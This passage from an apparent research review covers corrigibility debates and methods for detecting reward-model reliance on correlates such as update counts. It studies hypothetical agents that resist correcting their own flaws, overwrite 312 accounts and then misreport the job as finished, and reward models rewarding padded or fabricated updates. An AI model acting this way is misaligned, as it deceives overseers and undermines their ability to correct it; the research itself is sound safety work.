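Harms agrees with Christiano that an almost corrigible agent may help people correct it, but disagrees that every agent with roughly the right values will. Suppose an agent places 90% of its weight on giving people what they want and 10% on something odd, such as the number of smiles. If it gave up its interest in smiles, it could achieve at most 90% of what it now values. If it kept that interest and nudged people to care more about smiles, it might get 82% from satisfying them and 9% from the smiles, or 91% in total. It therefore has no reason to remove the flaw. In Harms's view, the basin exists only where people want to correct the agent and the agent wants to let them.

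In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) argues that even this process will stall. He compares it to designing a cargo ship by testing it on a lake. The tests reveal leaks and drag, but not how the ship will handle an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Shipbuilders can estimate that from what they know about waves and materials. AI developers have no comparable theory of how an agent will change once it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Retraining the agent after each visible failure may remove the evidence of the problem without fixing it.

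A commenter asked Gillen why the agent couldn't report problems as it began to notice them. Gillen agreed that it might if the change were gradual, for example as it came to realise how little its overseer knew. But he expects many changes to be too quick or too messy to catch. He considers this path "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining flaws that would pass every available test, and he admits that this method can exaggerate the risk.

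Christiano's original claim was more modest than the image of a basin suggests, because he accepted that some small changes to a system would destroy its corrigibility. He said the task was to build agents whose *likely* errors would not do so. Gillen doubts that anyone currently knows how to do this.

Harms has since moved towards Gillen's view. Two agents can behave almost identically even if their networks are very different, so closing a small gap in behaviour might require an entirely new system. He now expects researchers to run out of visible problems well before an agent is reliably corrigible, unless they develop a much better theory.

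He also found a serious error in his formula for how much power a person has over an agent. In simplified form, it is the average of

v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)),

where v and v′ are two sets of values drawn at random. The outcome when a person holds the first set of values in the brackets but acts on the second is f, and v scores that outcome.

For example, suppose people are equally likely to want red or blue. The colour someone wants is worth 1 to them, the other colour is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1 to everyone. A helpful agent supplies whatever colour a person's actions ask for. The difference is 0 when v and v′ match and 1 when they don't, so the agent's average score is 0.5. A destructive agent supplies the requested colour only when the person doesn't really want it, and otherwise ruins the world. Its differences are 0 and 2, so its average score is 1. The formula therefore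 gives a higher score to the destructive agent, which would ruin the world in the ordinary case where people ask for what they want.

Removing the second term would fix this, but the agent might then gather power whenever an instruction was ambiguous. Harms has abandoned the formula, though he still thinks corrigibility is a more promising target than human values. His mistake supports Wentworth's complaint that nobody can yet say exactly what the goal is, but it does not refute the idea of a single goal.

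### Experiments that would bear on the dispute

According to a note accompanying the interview with Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had tested Harms's proposal. What counts as a preference "on reflection" is partly a philosophical question, but experiments could test several other steps.

| Claim | Possible experiment |
|---|---|
| People prefer a correctable agent | Have raters compare a run that stops on command with one that ignores the order and finishes the job |
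| Training on approval teaches corrigibility | Train agents on general approval, then order them to stop in new jobs, varying how much they would gain by continuing |
| One goal is safer than several | Train one model for corrigibility alone and another for corrigibility and harmlessness, then test both where the two goals conflict |
| A near miss corrects itself | Let partly corrigible models propose changes to their own training, and score each version on tests kept out of that training |

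Harms, who suggested the comparison between one goal and several, also suggested leaving certain requirements out of the training data to see whether the model reconstructs them. If corrigibility is a simple and coherent concept, a model that has learned most of it should supply the rest. The company could include examples of obeying stop orders and asking before irreversible steps, but remove every example of an agent reporting its own mistake. It would then check whether an agent that had overwritten the 312 accounts admitted this without being asked. Harms thinks that, with a suitable data set, fine-tuning an existing open model would take a weekend and cost less than a couple of thousand dollars.

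The company would need to test the same model before fine-tuning, because the model may already have read about corrigibility. The company should also train a second model on plain obedience, to see whether that alone produces the reports. Only reports made during a job should count, since a model may be able to list a requirement without meeting it. If the model failed, Harms's claim that the concept is simple would look much weaker. If it succeeded, Gillen's objection would still stand, because the test doesn't cover an agent that has since redesigned itself.

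Harms suggests a similar test on people. Volunteers would read a short explanation of corrigibility and then say how a perfectly corrigible agent would act in various situations, with a prize for high scores. He says disagreement among the judges or among the best answers would be strong evidence against his proposal. Agreement would be weaker evidence in its favour, because everyone could be making the same mistake.

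## Collecting comparisons that separate the value from the correlate

An agent trained on approval can't learn the difference between informing its user and messaging its user unless some comparisons separate the two. Ordinary work produces few of these comparisons, called *conflict pairs*. In each, the more informative record contains fewer messages, so preferring information and preferring messages lead to different choices.

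### Overlap

A data set has *overlap* if every combination of the intended value and the correlate occurs in it. The database agent's records can be informative or uninformative, and busy or quiet, so overlap requires all four combinations. An archive of ordinary jobs would mostly contain informative, busy records and uninformative, quiet ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also require that every kind of rater have some chance of seeing every combination. An archive with all four kinds of record would still fail this requirement if engineers on live systems saw only the busy ones and prototype builders only the quiet ones. The type of task matters too. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing, so a preference for brevity measured on one doesn't carry over to the other. The company would similarly need all four kinds of record for risky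 jobs and for routine ones.

Truthfulness and instruction-following have a correlation of 0.63 across UltraFeedback, a public data set that scores answers on several qualities. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment on these two qualities, training at a similar correlation (0.6) was enough to reduce accuracy on conflict pairs from 64.5% to 59.7%.

### A crossed design

Suppose the company collects 400 natural comparisons. In 360 of them, the more informative record also has more updates, and raters choose it 88% of the time. In the other 40, the informative record is the quieter one, and raters choose it 60% of the time. Let *a* be the log-odds advantage of being the more informative record and *b* the advantage of having more updates. Then

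a + b = ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 1.99

a − b = ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41

which gives a ≈ 1.20 and b ≈ 0.79. Raters seem to care more about being informed than about updates, but that ranking depends entirely on the 40 conflict pairs. The other 360 reveal only the sum.

| | 40 conflict pairs | 200 conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, quiet record wins | 24 | 120 |
| 95% interval for its share of wins | 45% to 75% | 53% to 67% |
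| 95% interval for a − b | −0.23 to 1.04 | 0.12 to 0.69 |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if a = b | 27% | 0.6% |

The company is much more likely to be able to tell which weight is larger with 200 conflict pairs than with 40. If the true share is 60%, a sample of 40 would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five, and a sample of 200 about four times in five.

Natural collection would take 2,000 comparisons to produce 200 conflict pairs. A *crossed design* balances the combinations, for example with 200 conflict pairs and 200 pairs in which both features favour the same record. With 400 labels in either case, the crossed design lowers the standard error of a − b from 0.32 to 0.14, which justifies the small increase in the standard error of a + b from 0.16 to 0.22.

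To build this design, someone has to judge which record in each pair is more informative before the raters see it, and even a low error rate at this stage can distort the result. If the person sorting the 400 natural pairs gets 5% of them wrong, the conflict group contains 38 real conflicts and 18 ordinary pairs. Raters choose the quieter record in only 12% of those 18, so it wins about 45% of the whole group instead of 60%, and updates appear to matter more than information. If two people sort the pairs independently and the company keeps only those they agree on, the number of misplaced ordinary pairs falls from 18 to about one.

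The equations also assume that the two advantages add together. Pairs that differ in only one feature can test this. The fitted weights predict that raters will choose the more informative of two equally busy records 77% of the time, and the busier of two equally informative records 69% of the time. If updates matter much more when neither record is informative, a single weight can't describe their effect.

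### Randomising how often the agent reports

Political scientists face a similar problem when they ask why voters prefer one candidate to another. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that in a conjoint experiment, the researcher randomly combines attributes such as party, gender and education into profiles, and people choose between them. Randomisation removes the correlations between attributes, so the researcher can estimate each one's effect.

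The company could let the agent work normally and randomise how many of its routine messages the rater sees, while always showing the warning about the 312 accounts. This takes little extra work, because the same job can supply several versions of the record. It is also safer than telling the agent to send 2, 10 or 40 updates, chosen at random for each job. An agent told to send two might leave out the warning, which would make the record less informative as well as less busy.

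The method's weakness is that reading a record afterwards is different from receiving the messages during work. Forty interruptions in an afternoon may be maddening, but the same forty messages take only a few seconds to skim in a record. Live trials would capture this difference, but each label would take hours of engineers' time. With either method, the comparisons should include message counts well above what the agent sends now, because comparing 3 messages with 14 provides little evidence about an agent that later sends 60.

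### Writing counterfactual pairs

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two behaviours that differ in one feature and are otherwise as alike as possible. A writer could take the fourteen-message record and delete every routine status line, or add twenty empty ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend pairs like this because a difference in raters' choices then has only one likely cause. (Researchers also rewrite outputs to test a reward model they have already fitted.)

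Each pair needs a careful writer and a second person to check that the facts are unchanged. Deleting messages may leave the user replying to something that no longer exists, or create a two-hour gap that looks like a crash, and raters may react to the oddity. An edit may also remove useful information. For example, "Backup finished" looks routine, but an engineer might need it to decide whether an overwrite is reversible.

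The trainer can ask raters to label the pairs or assign the labels without them. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) assigns them without raters. It takes the preferred response in an existing comparison, changes its irrelevant features, and treats the original and altered versions as equally good by giving each an equal chance of being labelled the winner. Training on these ties pushes the policy to stop distinguishing between the two versions.

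Some ties are more useful than others. In Moya and colleagues' theory for DPO, a tie has no effect if the policy already gives both versions the same implied reward. A large gap between the rewards makes the effect stronger, though a tie can occasionally increase reliance on the irrelevant feature. The best selection rule requires a lot of computation to work out how the whole policy would adjust. A rule that needs less computation picks the ties with the largest gap, and under certain statistical assumptions it is the best rule that uses the gaps alone. In experiments that included language models, both rules needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance by the same amount.

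In the crossed-design example, adding 200 ties to the 400 natural comparisons would lower the weight on updates from 0.79 to about 0.29 and raise the weight on information from 1.20 to about 1.53. The model would then predict that the informative, quiet record wins 78% of conflict pairs, although real raters choose it 60% of the time. The ties are meant to make the model describe the raters less accurately in this way. They also require edits that leave the useful information unchanged. If an edit deletes a useful warning, the policy learns from the resulting tie that the warning doesn't matter.

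### Asking about one quality at a time

Raters could answer two questions instead of one: "In which run could you have stopped a mistake in time?" and "Which run's updates did you prefer?" The company could then train on the first answer and keep the second for users who like frequent updates. Extra questions take time, and the general impression described earlier can still influence both answers.

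The crossed design can measure how much raters' overall preference affects their answers to the first question. Suppose raters would pick the informative record 95% of the time if they judged only that question, but in 30% of cases they just repeat their overall preference. They would then pick the informative record 93% of the time when it is also the busier one and 85% of the time when it is the quieter one. With 200 pairs of each kind, the company would probably notice that gap. It would still have to rule out a real effect of update frequency, since frequent updates could help users notice a warning or bury it.

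Giving each question to different raters removes the most direct route for leakage but requires more raters. Factual questions also help. "Did the agent mention the mismatched accounts before it overwrote them?" leaves less room for a general impression than "Did the agent keep you informed?", but whoever writes the factual question must know about the accounts.

*Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) describes an automatic filter that uses separate scores to compare two responses on a named criterion and on overall quality. It keeps the pair only if the criterion accounts for a substantial part of the overall gap. This removes pairs in which most of the gap came from a larger model's polished style. At a fixed budget, the pairs that passed worked better as training data than those that failed.

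The filter also rejects pairs in which the response that better meets the criterion has lower overall quality. This is sensible if the overall score is sound, but if whoever gives that score likes busy feeds, the filter will throw out informative, quiet records, which are the ones the company needs.

### Showing raters the outcome

A record may not show what the agent did. The company can also show raters the state of both databases after the job, so they can see that the agent overwrote 312 accounts even though its cheerful message says the migration is finished. However, someone has to check the databases, and some consequences take weeks to appear.

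Outcomes can also distract raters from the intended value. If an agent overwrites the accounts without asking and happens to keep the right versions, the result looks perfect, and raters may reward that luck by preferring it to a run that stopped to ask. Showing raters the outcome together with a list of what the user knew at each irreversible step would make this mistake less likely.

### Experiments on the rating interface

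In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether an interface can change what people judge when they compare two paths. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains points for coins and earns 50 for reaching a goal. They then chose between pairs of short paths. A person could compare the points scored so far (the *partial return*) or how far each path's decisions fell short of the best possible ones (the *regret*). For example, a winning lottery ticket returns more than a losing one, but buying either may be a bad decision.

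The researchers tried to steer people towards one rule or the other. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the target rule.

| Change to the procedure | Target rule | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figure for each path | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach people the rule | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
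| | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach the rule in one game, then use another | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing the figures worked well, but it required the game's true reward, and no company has an equivalent for real jobs. Teaching also worked, except when people learned the harder rule and then had to learn a new game. Those participants found it harder to focus than the ones taught to count points, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause.

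Rewording the question is the easiest change. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices towards the path with more points by about ten percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no measurable effect, perhaps because people were already judging decisions. Rewording can also backfire. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to expected results, but it had no significant effect of that kind and instead shifted choices significantly towards the decision rule.

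Each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the figures. The statistical tests treated individual choices as the unit of analysis, so they may overstate how well the results would hold for other people. The large effects of teaching are still hard to dismiss.

People taught to count points followed the rule much more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices often produced poor policies. Most pairs contained paths of equal length. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect such a comparison, but it can change whether an agent earns more by finishing. The raters' greater consistency did not make up for the lack of pairs in which one path reached the goal early. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with labels generated by formula, good policies became more common.

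### Choosing the next comparison

With *active querying*, the trainer uses the feedback so far to decide what to ask next. In the worked example, a method that tracked its uncertainty about both weights would soon start selecting conflict pairs. According to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), careful selection reduces the comparisons needed to rank K answers from the order of K² log K to K log K, roughly a tenfold reduction for ten answers.

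According to the same paper, this requires immediate answers, time to wait between questions, and reliable raters. Companies usually collect labels in batches, and an engineer who needs an hour to compare two database jobs can't provide a quick sequence of answers. Choosing a new batch after each round is a workable compromise. A more serious problem is that a reward model can be confidently wrong. If it doesn't represent whether the user was told about a problem, its uncertainty won't identify pairs that differ in that respect, so a person still has to request them.

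Starting from an existing reward function can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose writing a reward function by hand and using preferences to repair it. The company could write a rule that rewards warnings before irreversible steps, then use its limited labels to find where the rule fails.

### Adding a small set of expert labels

The most trustworthy label might come from a senior engineer who repeats the job, inspects both databases and then compares the records. The company could afford perhaps 200 of these labels, and they would have little influence if it mixed them with ordinary ones. For example, if experts chose the informative record in 90% of 200 conflict pairs and ordinary raters chose it in 60% of another 1,000, the combined rate would be 65%.

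Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) ask in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* when plentiful labels from a less reliable source can reduce the number of expert labels needed. In their example, two patients describe the same morning headache in different words. A student doctor and an experienced doctor both recognise that the cases are alike. The student blames stress and suggests painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a test, because a headache after lying down can be serious. The student has grouped the patients correctly and only needs to learn a better response for the group.

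Their method therefore trains a model on the student's preferences, freezes most of it, and uses the expert labels to train a small *adapter* that changes the response given to each group. They prove that this helps under four conditions:

1. The two sources group situations identically, so that the expert would respond in the same way to two situations exactly when the student would.
2. Every pattern of response the expert would use is one the student uses somewhere, even if in the wrong place.
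3. A small number of dimensions, D, is enough to describe all these patterns.
4. Situations that the student treats almost alike never call for very different responses from the expert.

The bound on the number of expert labels grows exponentially with D if the adapter is used, and otherwise with the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompts, which Zhu and colleagues assume is far larger. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by roughly 130 if the dimension is 5, and by more than 10¹⁵ if it is 50. These worst-case figures assume that the first stage has recovered the shared structure perfectly, so they are better evidence that the adapter reduces the number of labels needed than of how much it does.

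Zhu and colleagues think that student doctors might meet the conditions but crowdworkers without medical training would not. In the database job, suppose one migration has mismatched accounts and another doesn't. An expert wants a warning only in the first. If ordinary raters would be equally happy with a stream of status lines in both, the first stage learns from their labels to group the two jobs together, and an adapter can then only change the response for the whole group. Before relying on cheap labels, the company should check that ordinary raters respond differently to the two jobs, even if they respond badly.

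### Does steering raters replace their preferences?

Several of these methods change what raters say. A critic could object that the company is no longer learning what people want, because it has chosen the answer itself and trained raters to give it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods are not meant to change a person's underlying reward function, only how the person uses it to state a preference. This claim is easier to defend in a game where the researchers taught everyone the rewards beforehand. An engineer comparing two database jobs has no agreed point values, and the question may help form the preference it is supposed to measure.

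The participants' views also give the objection some support. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), agreement with the rule averaged 6.3 among people taught to judge decisions and 4.2 among people taught to count points. Yet about three-quarters of choices in each group followed the taught rule. People can evidently apply a rule they only half accept, so following it is poor evidence that they endorse it.

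Even an unmodified interface influences the preferences annotators report. The question "Which run do you prefer?" directs their attention, usually to whatever is easiest to notice. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them.

The objection is strongest when the company presents steered labels as evidence of what its users want, and much weaker when the company says that the label measures a named quality, such as whether the engineer could have stopped the overwrite. Ties are the clearest case of the company substituting its own judgement, because no rater chooses the label. A company that uses them should also ask some raters the plain question and keep the answers. If those raters still choose the busier of two equally informative records 69% of the time, people like updates, and the company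 has to justify giving that preference less weight.

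## Testing a reward model for reliance on a correlate

Even after collecting better comparisons, the company may still have a reward model that rewards the number of updates. The model's *reliance* on updates is how much its score depends on them, measured on a stated set of examples called the *audit distribution*. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons. As Tien and colleagues found with robots, high accuracy on these comparisons doesn't rule out reliance on a correlate, because they contain the same correlation as the training data.

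In the earlier example of 400 natural comparisons, raters chose the more informative record in 88% of the 360 pairs where it was also the busier one and in 60% of the 40 conflict pairs. A reward model that only counts updates would agree with the raters 83% of the time (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.40), and one that scores only how well the record informs the user would agree 85% of the time. The two models differ only on the 40 conflict pairs, where they agree with the raters on 16 and 24 of them respectively, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

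Accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether a language reward model relies on a correlate. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human judgements of long answers to questions. It was 61.5% accurate on held-out comparisons, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72. A policy trained on this reward model beat its starting model in 58% of simulated comparisons, while a policy rewarded only for approaching a longer target length won 56%.

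### Correlation between score and updates

The cheapest test needs no new labels. The agent attempts each of several hundred jobs many times, and the company scores every record and correlates the scores with the number of updates. It can pool all the records, or it can calculate the correlation within each job and then average. The two methods can give very different answers, as in this made-up case:

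| Job | Updates in three records | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 2, 4, 6 | 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 |
| Risky | 12, 14, 16 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 |

The pooled correlation is 0.02, but the correlation within each job is 1. The agent can't swap a risky job for a routine one, but it can send more updates, each of which adds half a point. Conversely, if risky jobs have both more updates and higher scores, the pooled correlation is positive even when an extra update doesn't raise the score. The pooled correlation is also partly arbitrary, because only score differences within a job affect how well the reward model fits the labels.

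In *One Bias After Another*, a published method for correcting length bias cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. *PIKA* (2025) analysed 5,000 prompts with five answers each and found a pooled correlation of 0.31, with the longest answer scoring highest on 30.8% of prompts. *PIKA* reasonably concludes that length is not the dominant factor, but the longest answer would score highest on only 20% of prompts if length were irrelevant.

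A within-job correlation clearly above or below zero is a bad result. The company should check the sign for each type of job, because if the reward model scores updates higher on one type and lower on another, the two effects can cancel out in the overall correlation.

Even a strong within-job correlation between reward and updates doesn't prove that the reward model relies on updates. If informedness and updates have a correlation of 0.8 within jobs, the rewards from a model that scores only informedness will also have a correlation of 0.8 with updates. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* leaves open whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, partly because users sometimes ask for longer answers.

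### Accuracy on conflict pairs

Conflict pairs can distinguish those two reward models. Suppose the company tests both models on 200 conflict pairs and counts the more informative record in each pair as correct. The update counter gets 0% right and the other model gets 100%, although their held-out accuracies were 83% and 85%.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) is a public test of this kind for chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt, and guessing would score 50%. In "easy" pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "normal" pairs the styles match, and in "hard" pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

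The table adds results from two papers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on a very large curated data set, and *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained one on a smaller public data set.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
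| Gemma 2 9B (*Patterning in Practice*) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it did worse than guessing on hard pairs, scoring 28.4% on the hard maths pairs. SOLAR has the opposite problem and scores plain answers too highly. The normal pairs are needed to interpret the other results, because a model that does badly on them can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whatever their style.

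For the database agent, a bad result would be much lower accuracy on conflict pairs than on pairs with equal numbers of updates. Accuracy below 50% on conflict pairs would mean that updates usually outweigh information.

Some evidence suggests that this test predicts what training will do. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models trained on different data and found that those with higher hard accuracy in chat produced policies with less bias towards style, though four is a small sample. The hard pairs are also not perfectly controlled. A language model wrote the concise answers by summarising the detailed ones, and in chat the concise answers average 40 tokens (words or parts of words) against 350 or more for the detailed ones, so a concise correct answer also contains less information.

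A good result applies only to the audit distribution. *One Bias After Another* found that the last model in the table penalised long answers on school maths questions, where concise wrong answers could score higher than wordy correct ones. Taken alone, the model's 97% accuracy on easy pairs would suggest that it has no such bias.

The company can run the same tests on DPO's implied reward if it keeps the starting model. When Liu and colleagues left out the starting model, one DPO model's average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 54.4%.

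### Rewriting records to change one feature

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls the ideal *causal invariance*, meaning that changing a feature irrelevant to quality should leave the reward unchanged. To test this directly, the company needs counterfactual pairs, which it would usually ask a language model to write.

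Language models asked to change one attribute of a text also change others. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews so that they no longer began with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the opening but also fixed the spelling, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing only those two scores would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

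RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, deals with this by rewriting twice:

1. Label each text according to whether it has the feature.
2. Ask a language model to switch the feature and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the feature back in the rewritten text.
4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the feature from the score of the one with it.
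5. Average these differences over all the texts.

The estimate does not use the original's score. When GPT-4o restored the vowel in the example, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.

The method relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's side changes must follow the same pattern in both directions, and they must add to the score independently of the feature and the content. If *f* is the part of the score due to the feature and content, and *g* is the part due to side changes, the difference between the two rewrites is

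f(with feature) − f(without feature) + g(one rewrite) − g(other rewrite).

The last two terms have the same average, so they cancel over many texts. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is then correct on average and becomes more precise with more data.

They tested the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one experiment, they added typos only to reviews beginning with a vowel. As the typos increased, both the raw comparison of scores and the single rewrite showed a growing penalty for beginning with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In another, they replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and measured the effect of length on its scores. As they made positive reviews increasingly likely to be long, the raw comparison changed sharply, the single rewrite drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate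 again stayed near zero.

On real reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length than the raw comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Training can still lengthen answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on their question-answering reward, its output went from 100 to 230 tokens per answer. Training may lengthen answers even if padding alone doesn't raise the score, because a reward model can give credit for what longer answers tend to contain.

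Rewriting 25,000 film reviews in both directions cost about $60, but records of database jobs are far longer, so each would cost more to rewrite. The assumptions may also fail for updates. The rewriter may invent progress when it adds messages and drop facts when it removes them, so the unintended changes would depend on the direction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) warns of a similar problem, in which editing one quality unintentionally changes features that accompany it.

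### Testing the database agent's reward model

The company starts with the fourteen-message record, which includes the warning about the 312 accounts. A short script can insert twenty copies of "still running tests" without changing anything else, so this edit needs no second rewrite. Removing updates without losing what they told the user is harder, because a language model has to merge the fourteen messages into three while keeping every fact and leaving the warning before the overwrite. The model then splits the three messages back into fourteen. The scores in this example are invented.

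| Version of the record | Messages | Warning in time? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | Yes | 2.0 |
| Script adds 20 empty updates | 34 | Yes | 2.5 |
| Language model merges the messages | 3 | Yes | 2.1 |
| Language model splits them again | 14 | Yes | 2.4 |
| Script deletes only the warning | 13 | No | 1.6 |

Adding twenty empty updates raises the score by 0.5 points, or 0.025 per update. The language model's two versions give a similar estimate, since the one with eleven more messages scores 0.3 points higher, or about 0.027 per message. Comparing these two versions with each other is fairer than comparing the merged version with the original, because the language model also tidied the wording. The merged version scores 0.1 points *higher* than the original, which would wrongly suggest that updates slightly lower the score.

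The last row shows whether that reliance is large enough to matter. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, similarly tested their reward model on both off-topic and padded answers, since a good reward model's score should respond to topic drift but not to padding. Here, deleting the warning lowers the score by only 0.4 points, which sixteen empty updates would make up. If the effects add, a record with forty empty updates and no warning scores 2.0 − 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.6. At β = 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of that record against the original by about 400.

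The company should repeat the test on a few hundred records and report each type of job separately.

### Looking inside the reward model

Internal methods can suggest why a reward model gives the scores it does. In an early attempt, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output. The researchers made these maps either by calculating how sensitive the reward was to each pixel or by blurring one region at a time and recording how the reward changed.

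In the Atari game Seaquest, the map highlighted the score display. The display changes at the moment the player earns a point, so the model could predict reward from that change. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the model attended to the ball instead. A reward model for software agents could similarly rely on a running count of messages if its records included one.

In a simple grid world, saliency maps suggested that the reward model gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, since the agent covers the goal when it reaches it. The researchers tested this by deleting the goal from the picture, and the model predicted a reward close to 1 when it should have been 0. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations and handmade counterfactuals to test them.

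More recent work uses *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a feature from a model's internal activity. In *One Bias After Another*, probes separated wordy from concise answers with scores from 0.84 to 1.00 across five reward models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows only that the information is present. To test whether the reward depends on it, the researchers removed the direction corresponding to length from the model's activity. In an older model, the pooled correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07, which is good evidence that the model relied on length.

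A reward model can rely on a correlate even when a probe finds little sign of it. Probes were much worse at separating agreement with a user's wrong answer from agreement with a right one, with scores from 0.49 to 0.77. Yet the same five reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right.

With a *sparse autoencoder*, developers can look for features without listing them in advance. It represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and people can interpret many of these features. *SAFER* (2025) selects the features that differ most between chosen and rejected answers, then uses GPT-4o to rate their relevance to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so that developers can trace each score to a small number of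 features.

These features can be confounded too. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 highly rewarded pieces of reasoning with 1,000 poorly rewarded ones, and the highly rewarded ones are also longer. A feature that separates the groups might detect good reasoning, or just a longer or more complete solution. Similarly, if informative records usually contain many messages, a feature labelled "keeps the user informed" could just track the number of messages. The company would need conflict pairs or rewrites to find out.

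### False alarms

Inserted updates may be more informative than they look. Many people who used Operator didn't realise when it had run into an error, so "still running tests" would have been useful to them. A reward model may therefore be right to give such a message some credit.

The company can test whether the reward model is crediting reassurance or the number of updates by adding 1, 5, 20 and 60 updates to the same record. If the credit is for reassurance, most of it should come from the first few updates. If the sixtieth adds as much as the first, the reward model is probably responding to the number of updates. Engineers can also read the added messages and say whether any would have changed what they did next. These checks matter most for rewrites by a language model, which may have added real information.

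A test can also find a real flaw that does little harm in training. Michaud and colleagues put a second goal in their grid world, and the learned reward gave roughly 0 for reaching a goal when it should have given 1. But it gave slightly less everywhere else, so a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. They also warn that their methods can miss problems and create a false sense of security.

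### Confounds that nobody listed

All the tests on records need someone to name the feature first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates that step. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other language models write versions of each answer with and without the feature. The search keeps features that raise the reward but that a separate AI judge rates unfavorably, then tries variations on them. The final checks use new prompts and three different rewriters, which makes it less likely that the result comes from the way one rewriter edits text.

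The researchers applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model that did so well on hard pairs. They found 17 candidate biases and confirmed 10 on fresh prompts. The strangest was a preference, on some topics, for three spaces between words. Nobody would have thought to test for this, and the search found it by chance, starting from a typo in one sampled answer. Another candidate, similar to the database agent's problem, was a preference for made-up updates claiming that the assistant had run a search and reporting what it found.

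The search can find a symptom of a wider bias. For example, one candidate was an unsourced quotation from a named official in answers about events that never happened. When the researchers tested invented details in general, the details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time.

In a similar search, *RewardExplainer* (2026) found six likely biases in another reward model from just 50 pairs of answers. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in AI judges, found fewer new ones in each round. That may mean only that its search method missed the biases that remained. There is also a proof that no fixed test set is enough.

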